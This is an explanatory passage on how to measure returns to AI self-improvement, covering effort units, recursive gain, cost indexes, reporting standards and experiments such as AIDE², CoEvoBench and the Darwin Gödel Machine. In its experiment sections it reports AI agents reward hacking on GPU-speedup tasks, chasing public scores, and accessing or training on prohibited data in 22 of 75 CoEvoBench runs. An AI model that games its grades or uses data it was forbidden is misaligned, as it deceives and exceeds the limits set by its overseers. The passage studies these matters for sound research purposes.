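The best measure depends on what the score is for. A customer with 1,000 separate tasks cares about percentage points, because the three cycles solve 250, 125 and then about 62 more of them. A customer whose jobs each consist of ten such tasks in a row, where one failure ruins the job, cares about completed jobs instead. If failures are independent, the agent completes 0.1 percent of these jobs at first, then 6, 26 and 52 percent, so the gains get bigger every cycle.

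Measuring gains in percentage points also assumes that all parts of the scale are equally difficult. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure, warns that going from 70 to 80 percent may be much harder than going from 0 to 10. Log-odds partly correct for this. The simplest statistical models of test-taking assume that the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty, so a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on easy and hard tasks.

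METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling at 100 percent by measuring the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, but multiplying the horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose horizon passed through the easier range would seem to accelerate even if its ability rose at a constant rate.

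### What each unit of effort leaves out

Suppose the agent's three cycles took ten, six and three days, and 40, 20 and 10 hours of staff time. The agent used 100 million, 300 million and 900 million tokens, while the price of a token halved from each cycle to the next. The table shows how many halvings of the error rate a fixed amount of effort produced in each cycle. For each unit of effort, the amount is set so that the first cycle's value is 1.

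| Effort | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten days | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 40 staff hours | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 million tokens | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| $1,000 of tokens | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| $7,000 of tokens and staff time | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The last row adds wages of $150 an hour, which brings the cost of the three cycles to $7,000, $4,500 and $3,750. Returns per dollar fall if the developers count only tokens and rise if they also count wages, because the agent took over work that people used to do.

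Counting by cycle leaves out how many proposals the agent tested and rejected, and testing is often the largest part of the effort. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a full run at about $13,000 on one set of software tasks and attributes most of it to grading. In the main experiments of *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), two models used 1.84 billion tokens. Only about 6 percent of those tokens were used to write or revise the material the agents carried forward, and the rest were used to do tasks and check candidates.

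In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show that leaving out the tokens spent on updates can reverse a comparison. They ran six methods on streams of programming and computer-terminal tasks, and counted the tokens spent on every attempted update, including those the agent rejected. In three of the methods, between 75 and 94 percent of the update tokens went to verification, mostly rerunning the agent on tasks it had already done. On one stream of 89 tasks, Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites the agent's harness, used 184 million tokens to do the tasks, while an agent that kept a short note about its past failures used 214 million. But rewriting the harness took another 578 million tokens, while keeping the notes took less than one million, and the note-keeping agent solved one more task.

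That result depends partly on the length of the task stream. If Meta-Harness had stopped updating after 89 tasks and kept using fewer tokens per task, its savings over the note-keeping agent would have offset the resources used for the updates after about 1,700 tasks. A fair comparison therefore has to include how long the developers expect to use the improved agent.

Calendar time leaves out differences in budget and in how much work runs in parallel, and it can mislead when runs have different lengths. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record in an 8.7-day run, and its Opus 5 closed 54 percent in a 2.9-day run. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent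 and Opus 5 about 36 percent.

Developers may also switch to a better base model, the language model inside the harness, between cycles. The agent's score then rises for reasons unrelated to its own work, and the run's total leaves out the effort spent training the new model. No choice of effort unit fixes this, so developers have to keep the base model the same or report the change.

Staff hours leave out the machines' work, and people remember their hours poorly. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One also estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and those hours were not tied to any particular improvement.

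Tokens vary widely in price. *SelfSearch* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20 per million tokens that the model writes and $0.02 per million tokens of stored text that it rereads. This difference matters for self-improving agents because they read far more than they write. Input made up about 98 percent of the update tokens for two of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. Token counts also leave out the cost of the computers that run an agent's experiments, which was around 70 to 90 percent of the total cost in most of METR's agent runs.

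Dollars can combine all these inputs, but prices change for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the invented run, the price of tokens halved each cycle, so spending on tokens rose only 125 percent while token use increased ninefold. Published costs may also differ from what people paid. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* bases its costs on public list prices, which exclude discounts and free allowances.

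Counting computing operations removes the effect of prices and of differences in model size. It leaves out people's work and doesn't capture the benefit of cheaper or more efficient chips. But computation is a natural unit for the software loop, which concerns what a fixed set of computers can achieve.

### Feedback and dates need different accounts

In the accelerating example based on Jones's equation, each doubling of efficiency needed more hours of AI research than the last but took less calendar time. Because the computers ran continuously, each doubling also used less computation. The loop supplies its own AI research hours, but the computers come from outside. To find out whether a loop can sustain acceleration, researchers therefore need to count all the outside resources it uses, including those used in failed attempts.

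Suppose an improved agent gets 20 percent more research out of each hour of computing. The next improvement takes 10 percent more research than the last if the developers count only successful proposals, but 30 percent more if they include rejected proposals and grading. By the partial count, the next cycle needs 1.10/1.20, or 0.92, times as much computing, and the loop appears to be speeding up. By the full count, it needs 1.30/1.20, or 1.08, times as much, and the loop is slowing down.

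Leaving out part of the effort does no harm if that part is always the same share of the total. Grading's share is unlikely to stay the same, because smaller gains are harder to distinguish from luck. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, the agent that went from 50 to 93.75 percent would need about six times as many test runs to confirm its third gain as its first with the same confidence.

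A forecast of when an agent will reach some level has to use calendar time and account for any new staff and computers its developers expect to add. Sunehag notes that when people and machines work in parallel, an improvement takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Cutting staff time from 40 hours to 20 can therefore halve the duration, but only if people were the slower part. Once machines are slower, removing more human work doesn't save any time. A sudden drop in cycle time can thus be a one-off effect of automation, without any feedback.

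### Recursive gain

Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement rests on a measure called recursive gain, which compares a system, the producer, with the successor that it helped to build. Let W be the least work a system needs to improve on itself by an amount q. Recursive gain is positive if

W(successor, q) < W(producer, q)

or if the successor can achieve a larger improvement than its producer could with the same work. Both systems must receive the same amount of outside information, since a good hint can replace a great deal of searching. The producer must also have really contributed. Researchers can check this by changing some part of the producer, such as a debugging tool, and seeing whether that affects how the successor is made.

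Each system has to improve on its own score rather than reach a fixed one. An agent that starts at 87.5 percent will probably need less work to reach 90 than one that starts at 75, but that doesn't mean it is better at improving agents.

The definition specifies how to treat effort but not which gains count as comparable. In the invented run, the second and third gains are equal if q is a halving of the error rate, but the third is half as large if q is measured in percentage points. The choice can also determine how fast capability must grow for recursive gain to be positive. Suppose capability has no ceiling, computing power is fixed and work means computation. If q is a fixed number of points, exponential growth is enough, because each additional ten points arrive sooner than the last ten. If q is a fixed percentage, the growth rate has to rise, which is the condition for explosive improvement.

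W is also hard to measure because it is a minimum over every possible way of succeeding. A successful run gives only an upper bound on W. If the successor finishes with fewer tokens than the producer, it may have been lucky, or the producer may have missed a route that used fewer tokens. Sunehag's version for probabilistic systems is more practical. It compares the budgets at which the two systems succeed with the same probability, and researchers can estimate those budgets by repeating the runs.

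Sunehag keeps human and machine work separate and compares each under a common limit on the other. With these separate comparisons, researchers can see when a successor needs fewer staff hours but more computation, as in the invented run. Whether this is progress depends on which input is scarce, so researchers need prices or a fixed budget to judge the overall result.

### The expenditure horizon

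METR proposes using money to compare agents with people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so their curves of improvement against spending cross. One explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, an agent that beats a person at $1,000 can't double its gain by running again, because it has already found most of the improvements it can.

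METR estimated the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Using interviews and a language model's estimates of how long each contribution took, it calculated that each one percent reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

The work needed for a one percent gain hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR says this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, near zero, but doubts this would hold over a wider range. The result also depends on the choice of units. A one percent gain saves 1.8 seconds when training takes three minutes and 0.9 seconds when it takes one and a half, so the time saved per hour of work fell by about half even though the percentage gain per hour hardly changed.

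METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing to speed up a version that trained in about 86 seconds. It remeasured their claimed improvements, because agents that test many variants will sometimes record a lucky result. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest, reducing training time by about 1.5 percent, which is equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

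Some of that progress was of limited use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Human cost of a one percent gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
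| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The estimates from METR's interviews could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so I would treat the dollar figures as very rough. The re-tested speedups are more reliable. Only the agents' costs include computing, though the human contributors said they had spent little on it.

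The expenditure horizon shows whether agents are worth paying for, which affects how quickly companies automate research. It doesn't measure feedback, because it compares an agent with people, not with its predecessor. It also covers only agents working alone, although people using agents may do better than either alone. Once an agent outperforms people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR suggests that researchers could then measure the return on agents' work as they do for people, in dollars per one percent gain.

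### An index of falling task costs

Burtsev's cost-based measure of capability has no ceiling. For each task in his fixed set, let c₀ be the lowest cost of completing it at the start and c the lowest cost now. The capability index is the weighted average of

ln(c₀ / c)

over all the tasks. Suppose that there are three equally weighted tasks. The cost of one falls from $100 to $50, the cost of another falls from $40 to $10, and the third stays at $10. The logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0, which average 0.69, the same as if every cost had halved.

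Burtsev calculates both costs at the same prices, so cheaper tokens do not raise the index unless a system also needs fewer tokens. The index rises by the same amount each time costs halve. This makes it better suited to growth models than an index of benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would first have to be converted into efficiency.

The index cannot include a task that neither people nor machines could do at the start, because such a task has no finite starting cost. This excludes what is arguably the most important kind of progress. The index can include tasks that only people could do, because Burtsev's system includes human researchers, and the starting cost can be what people would have charged. Another problem is that the lowest possible cost is as hard to observe as Sunehag's least work.

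*SelfSearch* uses a simpler cost measure, the average amount an agent spends per task compared with the original agent. An agent can lower this average by giving up early on hard tasks, so the paper also compares costs on only the tasks that both agents solved. Giving up doesn't improve this second figure, but the figure ignores newly solved tasks. Both figures describe the agent that self-improvement produced. They exclude the cost of searching for that agent, so they don't measure the return on self-improvement.

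### Measures for whole companies

An AI company cannot rerun its own history with an older model to see how much the newer one helped. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies could track instead. Some cover safety and oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. Five are especially relevant to returns:

- **Compute efficiency** is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all contribute to it, and it says nothing about whether the highest achievable score has risen.
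- **Researcher time** is how staff divide their hours between their own research and activities such as directing AI systems and checking their output. Tracking software could record it, but not how much mental effort the checking takes.
- **Headcount** covers the number, seniority and performance of researchers. It may rise even as automation spreads, because people become more valuable while some tasks still need them.
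- **Compute distribution** is the division of computing power between training, experiments, customers and the company's own AI agents. A shift towards internal agents suggests more automation.
- **Capital share** is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. It should rise as AI replaces staff, but larger training runs or more expensive chips would also raise it.

In the invented run, capital share rises from 14 percent in the first cycle to 33 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. This correctly shows a shift from people to machines, but it doesn't measure the return on that automation, because the figures would be the same even if the agent had stopped improving.

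Compute efficiency measures the output of software research, while headcount and compute distribution measure its inputs, so together they could give a better estimate of r than public data allow. Chan and colleagues consider most of these figures fairly easy to collect. The main obstacle is secrecy, since how a company distributes its computing power would reveal its strategy. They suggest that companies report the figures to governments confidentially, possibly with totals published for the whole industry.

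Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures lag behind events, and that research could be almost fully automated but still held back by one task that humans do. Automating that task might barely change the measures but greatly speed up progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the proposal sets no level at which automation becomes excessive. Growth models do have a threshold, but it applies to the strength of the feedback, which none of the 14 measures captures on its own.

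### A minimum reporting standard

Even a complete account of a run needs a baseline with the same budget, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the agent improved or just had more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether rewriting a harness was a better use of a budget than trying each task several times. Given five attempts per task and access to the grading tests, the original harness solved an average of 82 percent of terminal tasks. The rewritten harnesses solved about 70 percent, barely more than the 68 percent the original solved with one attempt. Rewriting did better on long games, where it beat repeated refinement of the agent's play by 80 percent on one benchmark with the same budget.

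An agent that judges its own work can also reinforce its own blind spots. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends using a different model or version as the judge, and keeping some outside check such as human annotations. Together with the lessons from the other measures, this gives the following minimum:

1. **Starting point.** Name the base model, harness, hardware and tools, and report every change to them during the run. List any help from people, including hints.
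2. **Raw results for every cycle.** Give the numbers of successes and failures, so that readers can calculate percentage points, error rates or log-odds for themselves. Use tasks kept out of the improvement process, say who or what graded them, and test the final versions again to remove lucky results.
3. **Total effort for every cycle.** Report staff hours, computing for experiments, and tokens separated into new input, stored input and output. Include rejected proposals and grading, and give the prices used to convert these into dollars.
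4. **Dates.** Record when each cycle started and ended, and how much work ran in parallel.
5. **A baseline with the same budget.** Spend as much on repeated attempts by the original agent as on improving it.
6. **A test of producer and successor.** Give both versions the same improvement task, budget and information, and repeat the runs often enough to compare how reliably they succeed. State which gains count as equal before starting.

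Companies could keep the same accounts for each generation of models, adding headcount and how they divided their computing power. They would also need to say how much of each new model's training they attribute to the previous model's work.

The test comparing the producer with its successor takes the most resources because it requires many complete improvement runs from both versions. Researchers who can't run it can still publish the other five items, which are enough to show that an agent improved and what resources the improvement took, but not that the agent became better at improving itself.

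## Experiments on agents that improve agents

When one agent rewrites another, the improver is the agent that does the rewriting, and the product is the rewritten agent, which does ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs. A better product can be valuable in itself, but a feedback loop needs a better improver, because the improver does the next round of rewriting. Most published experiments keep the improver fixed and measure only the product. Their results show how gains change as the product gets better, but not whether those gains speed up later improvement.

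### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while its language model stays the same. The system tests each change, unlike the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, the parent edits its own code, and the resulting agent attempts a set of coding tasks. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

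On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A version that lacked the archive and always rewrote its latest working agent reached only 23 percent. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or more than $700 for each percentage point.

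To test the improver, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its gains soon tapered off, and it stopped at 39 percent. On Polyglot, a second set of coding tasks, the version with the fixed improver reached 28 percent and the self-improving system reached 38 percent. Three runs of the full system there had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at rewriting agents as well as at coding tasks. However, the separate model that read the test results and suggested each agent's next change stayed the same throughout.

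Later systems start from much stronger agents, which makes their gains look smaller. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares two successors of the Darwin system on 60 SWE-bench tasks, with 200 evaluations each. Both started at 68.3 percent. One reached 73.3 percent and the other 78.3 percent. The larger gain, 10 points, is a third of the Darwin system's 30, but it removed 32 percent of the remaining failures, compared with 37.5 percent for the Darwin system. It is also only six more tasks, so it is much less certain.

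Gains within a run don't always shrink. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, the histories of the two best agents both include three changes that added 10, 10 and 22 percentage points, in that order.

### Two loops and a hidden grade

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment at the company Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate machine-learning model. It edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one so far. The inner loop then runs the rewritten agent on every task to grade it.

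The dollar budget covers the agent's tokens and the computing for its experiments, so an agent can earn a higher grade by wasting less but not by spending more. The final agent in the main run replaced the full history of its earlier attempts with a short summary. This made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter than the original agent's and left money for more attempts.

The research agent sees a public score while it works on a task, and it could find tricks that raise this score without solving the task any better. So its grade comes from separate data that it never sees, and a rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its hidden grade is higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed this test had beaten the current best on the public score, so a system that relied on public scores would have accepted them.

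The tasks covered training machine-learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner loop used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because grading a rewrite costs much more than proposing one.

In the main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run, but after the first two, the waits between them were 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 proposals, which shows no clear slowdown. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number varies a lot from run to run.

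Some of the rise in the grade may not reflect better research. Grades are noisy, and a rewrite that gets a lucky grade becomes the starting point for later rewrites. One change in the final agent also fixed a bug in a task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed.

### Results on outside tasks

For these reasons, the stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested the initial agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent under the same limits. On two of the benchmarks, each attempt at a task had a $5 budget.

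| Benchmark | Initial agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. The result on the weather task is striking because no selection task resembled it, but the result comes from one task with three repeats, and the initial and production agents' results varied widely between repeats.

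By step 47, the agent had made 70 percent of its eventual gain on ALE-Bench and 96 percent on FML-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, it scored slightly higher at step 47 than at the end, though the differences are within the margin of error. The last two accepted rewrites, made after step 47, therefore raised the hidden grade but clearly improved outside performance only on ALE-Bench, so the grade alone would overstate progress in the second half of the run.

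The gains do not seem to come from gaming the scores. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the speedups remained when the programs ran inside real training jobs. They counted a program as reward hacking if it crashed or lost more than half its speedup. The reward hacking rate fell from 55 percent for the initial agent to 39 percent at step 47 and 32 percent at step 85.

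The final harness also helped models that were not used in the run. With $20 per attempt on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the initial one. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the final harness.

### The ignition test

Weco's production agent did the outer-loop work throughout the main run, editing each accepted agent in turn. No accepted agent took over the editing, so the main run had seven successes but no complete improvement cycle.

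To find out whether an improved agent would do this work better, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had the step-47 agent and the production agent each try to improve the step-47 agent in three separate runs of 50 steps. A clear win for the step-47 agent would have meant the loop had produced a better improver than the one that created it.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent's average reached its final range after about 20 steps and the production agent's after about 40, which may mean the step-47 agent finds improvements sooner. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs. More runs would help, but even these six would take about 24 days in total at the main run's pace.

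The step-47 agent tied with a production agent that took people two years to develop. It could still be a far better improver than the pared-down agent that began the main run, which the test did not include. That comparison matters more for acceleration, because it would measure how much the loop had added to its own ability to improve agents.

### CoEvoBench

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models the task of improving an agent built on a small, untuned language model. They could change both the agent's model and its harness. Each had 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 to spend on help from a teacher model. Each made three runs in each of five domains: software repair, terminal commands, everyday apps, telecom customer service, and tool use with memory.

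The researchers could study one set of tasks in full. On a second set, they saw only scores, which they used to compare versions of the agent. A third set stayed hidden until the end. The table shows averages over each researcher's 15 runs with the larger of two small models. The average score is weighted across the five domains, and the API cost excludes the teacher model.

| AI researcher | Average test score (%) | Harness edits | Training jobs | Points gained from submitted training | API cost |
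| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.2 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 13.0 | $100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 12.3 | $120 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | $23 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.4 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | $160 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 | $49 |

The unmodified agent scored about 1 percent. A reference system, which combined an instruction-tuned version of the same model with a good harness, scored 37 percent. Astra closed more than four fifths of that gap. Spending more or training more did not reliably improve results. Qwen3.8-max cost the most and came fourth, while Kimi K3 ran the most training jobs and came last.

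In runs that improved on the original agent, the first candidate typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. Among 28 such runs that passed an audit for cheating, the first candidate brought the largest gain in 25. This pattern of early gains held in all five domains.

However, the first candidate often took a lot of work, because researchers could test versions on the visible tasks before submitting one for a score. They also started from an agent that could do almost nothing. The three-quarters figure therefore doesn't measure the return on the first hour or dollar spent.

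A different bias makes the later gains look too large. The researchers compared many candidates on the same tasks, so the best score is partly luck. In one Astra run on the app tasks, the chosen agent solved 42 of 51 tasks in the set used for comparison but only 22 of 51 in the hidden set. This luck raises the best candidate's score more than the first one's, so the first candidate's true share of the gain may be even higher than three quarters.

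### The shuffling test

Later candidates were also less likely to set a new best. In runs with at least five candidates, the share that set a new best fell by more than 50% from the first half of the work after the first candidate to the second half.

New bests would become rarer even if the work got no harder. If scores came in random order, the second candidate would have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, and the tenth a one-in-ten chance. To allow for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates within each run and counted how often new bests appeared. In the first half, the real order produced new bests more often than the shuffled order, so feedback was leading to better agents. In the second half, new bests were no more frequent than chance would produce.

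The same arithmetic applies to AIDE². If its initial agent and 99 rewrites were 100 independent draws from the same distribution, about 4.2 rewrites would set a new best on average. The main run had seven, but the average over all three runs is 4.3, about what chance would produce if the other two runs were equally long. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence that later agents built on earlier ones. The outside benchmarks are good evidence that the final agent was better, but a lucky search could have found such an agent without building on earlier ones.

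The longest run in CoEvoBench was Astra's on the app tasks, with 16 candidates. Gains came quickly after the first candidate, but only two more came in the long stretch that followed. Both of those later gains came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to suit it.

### Where the loop broke

Training and harness changes could undo each other's benefits. In the Astra run whose chosen agent solved 42 of the 51 comparison tasks, the first round of training raised the number solved from 30 to 35. Astra then improved the harness. With the new harness, the untrained model solved 38 tasks, but the trained one solved only 34 because it had learned habits that suited the old harness. Retraining on examples from the new harness raised the number to 42. Part of the effort in a later cycle can therefore go into recovering an earlier gain.

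Xiao and colleagues trace much of the gap between strong and weak research agents to how they used their results. On software repair, Astra and Qwen3.8-max both found that the small model could not follow the required format for its actions. Astra rewrote the interface to suit the model, tried a short training run, and abandoned training when the score fell. Qwen3.8-max committed to training before checking whether it helped, and compared the trained and untrained models only late in the run.

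On terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max did make the comparison and found no benefit from training. It attributed this to a lack of data, generated more and trained again. It also often chose its final agent by the score on the tasks its training data had come from, where a model can score higher by memorising the answers. A self-improvement loop that selects agents this way can show gains in every cycle without improving at all.

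More seriously, the audit found that in 22 of the 75 runs with the larger model, the AI researcher had accessed prohibited data, and in six of those it had also trained on the data. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.3 accounted for 20 of the 22, and Astra for none. Xiao and colleagues removed the trained weights from all these runs before scoring them.

CoEvoBench measures only the agent being improved. Astra, which did the improving, stayed the same model throughout each run, and the small agent it worked on never did any research. The falling gains therefore come from a fixed improver working on an increasingly good agent.

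### Searches for better training data

An earlier benchmark, *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents control over the training data but not the harness. Four agents created training data for a fixed model on six benchmarks, with one search per agent and benchmark, or 24 in total. Each search had a nominal limit of 16 hours and $500 for training.

A later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of the 24 searches. Only one search reached its best score on its final attempt. Of the other 23, 18 ended with a worse attempt and five matched their best, which were the only possible outcomes once they had continued past their best score. Searches typically had four or five valid attempts, so chance alone would put the best one last in about five of the 24. The agents may simply have tended to stop after a disappointing result.

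The cost curves show how much a search can spend after its score peaks. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 7.9 to 15.7 percent for $45, but by the time it had spent $69, its latest attempt scored 13.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra peaked at 14.6 percent after $90 and then spent another $97 without improving on it.

A search can still find improvements after a flat stretch. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 percent for eight valid attempts, then jumped to 55 percent. An estimate of its returns made after the eighth attempt would have been far too low.

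Changing the search method can also improve results on the same task. *Gödel Forest* (2026) coordinates several lines of search and gives them a shared memory. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains bug reports in several programming languages, it scored 30 percent for $337, while Sonnet 5 searching alone scored 22 percent for $364. The difference is about eight tasks in 100, so some of it may be luck.

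Meng and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to real self-improvement, in which the model Kimi K2.6 created training data for itself. The original model solved 33 percent of the software tasks. The first new version to complete an evaluation solved 8 percent, and later ones reached 21 or 22 percent. Scores rose during the search, but after 12 hours and about $739, every new version was still worse than the original, so the return on the cycle was negative.

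The best of these versions, which scored 22 percent, was almost untrained. The agent had trained it on one short example for a single tiny step to check whether training itself was doing damage, and this should have left the model nearly unchanged. Either luck or something in the set-up, rather than the training data, probably explains much of the shortfall, so this is weak evidence about how well Kimi K2.6 can improve itself in general.

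### Which designs test the improver

A fixed improver can also produce a rising score, so researchers have to test an improver by comparing it with another on the same task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver meets this condition, but it relies on the fact that fixing bugs and rewriting an agent are both coding tasks. An agent that gets better at one is likely to get better at the other. *Hyperagents* points out that an agent trained to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

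The experiments in *Hyperagents* separate skill at doing tasks from skill at improving agents. Each agent has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the whole agent, including itself. The researchers first let these agents evolve on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. They then measured how well the agents could produce new agents in a different domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that rewrites agents. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, because skill at reviewing papers could not have explained the result. The researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models, the tasks and the evaluation method all stayed fixed.

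*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a related idea in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the Darwin system and one of the two systems in the comparison that started at 68.3 percent. It guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform overall, so it favours agents that lead to good successors, even if their own scores are modest.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that existing systems almost always use a fixed program to make improvements. Their own system changes an agent's training data, harness or model weights, and can also rewrite its procedure for proposing those changes. This could make the system better at improving agents, but showing that it had would require comparing the old and new procedures on the same task.

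| Experiment | What does the improving | What the design tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE², main run | Weco's production agent throughout | Product |
| CoEvoBench | The same AI researcher throughout | Product |
| RSIBench-Data, main searches | The same AI researcher throughout | Product |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed-improver baseline | Successive agents, or the original agent | Improver, in coding |
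| AIDE², ignition test | The step-47 agent, or the production agent | Improver, against a human-built rival |
| *Hyperagents*, transfer test | Improvers evolved in other domains | Improver, in a new domain |

Even a clear win in one of the last three designs would not show that a loop can accelerate. Giving two improvers the same job is the right way to compare their skill, but in a real loop the successor has to improve a better product. Burtsev's ratio compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and a same-job comparison gives evidence only about the feedback. Sunehag's criterion covers both, because it requires each version to improve on itself with the same resources.

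Gains can therefore shrink every round even with a better improver. To keep them from shrinking, each round would have to produce a new improver that is better than the last by enough to offset the growing difficulty. None of these experiments has included such a chain of improvers with equal budgets and enough repeats to measure it.

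## What falling gains within a run do and do not show

Without tests of a chain of improvers, people often argue about acceleration from the shape of a single run. Gains shrink over the course of most runs. In CoEvoBench, for example, the first candidate typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. Several different causes can flatten the curve, and whether the flattening is evidence against an explosion depends on the cause.

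### The best of many random tries

Suppose an improver never learns. The quality of each proposal is a random draw from the same bell curve, and the developers keep the best proposal so far. On average, the best of the first 10 proposals is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the next 90 raise the best by another 0.97, and the next 900 raise it by another 0.73. The gains shrink even though the improver is as good at the end as at the start and good proposals have not become rarer.

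These sizes depend on the bell curve. If outstanding proposals are more common, as in an exponential distribution, the best of 10 is 1.93 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 4.19 above it. Both distributions produce the same average number of new bests, 4.2 in 100 draws, not counting the first draw.

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and chance alone would produce at least that many new bests about 11 percent of the time. Two of the seven came in the second half of the run, and chance would produce at least two there about 15 percent of the time. Neither result is rare enough to rule out luck, especially since the other two runs accepted fewer rewrites.

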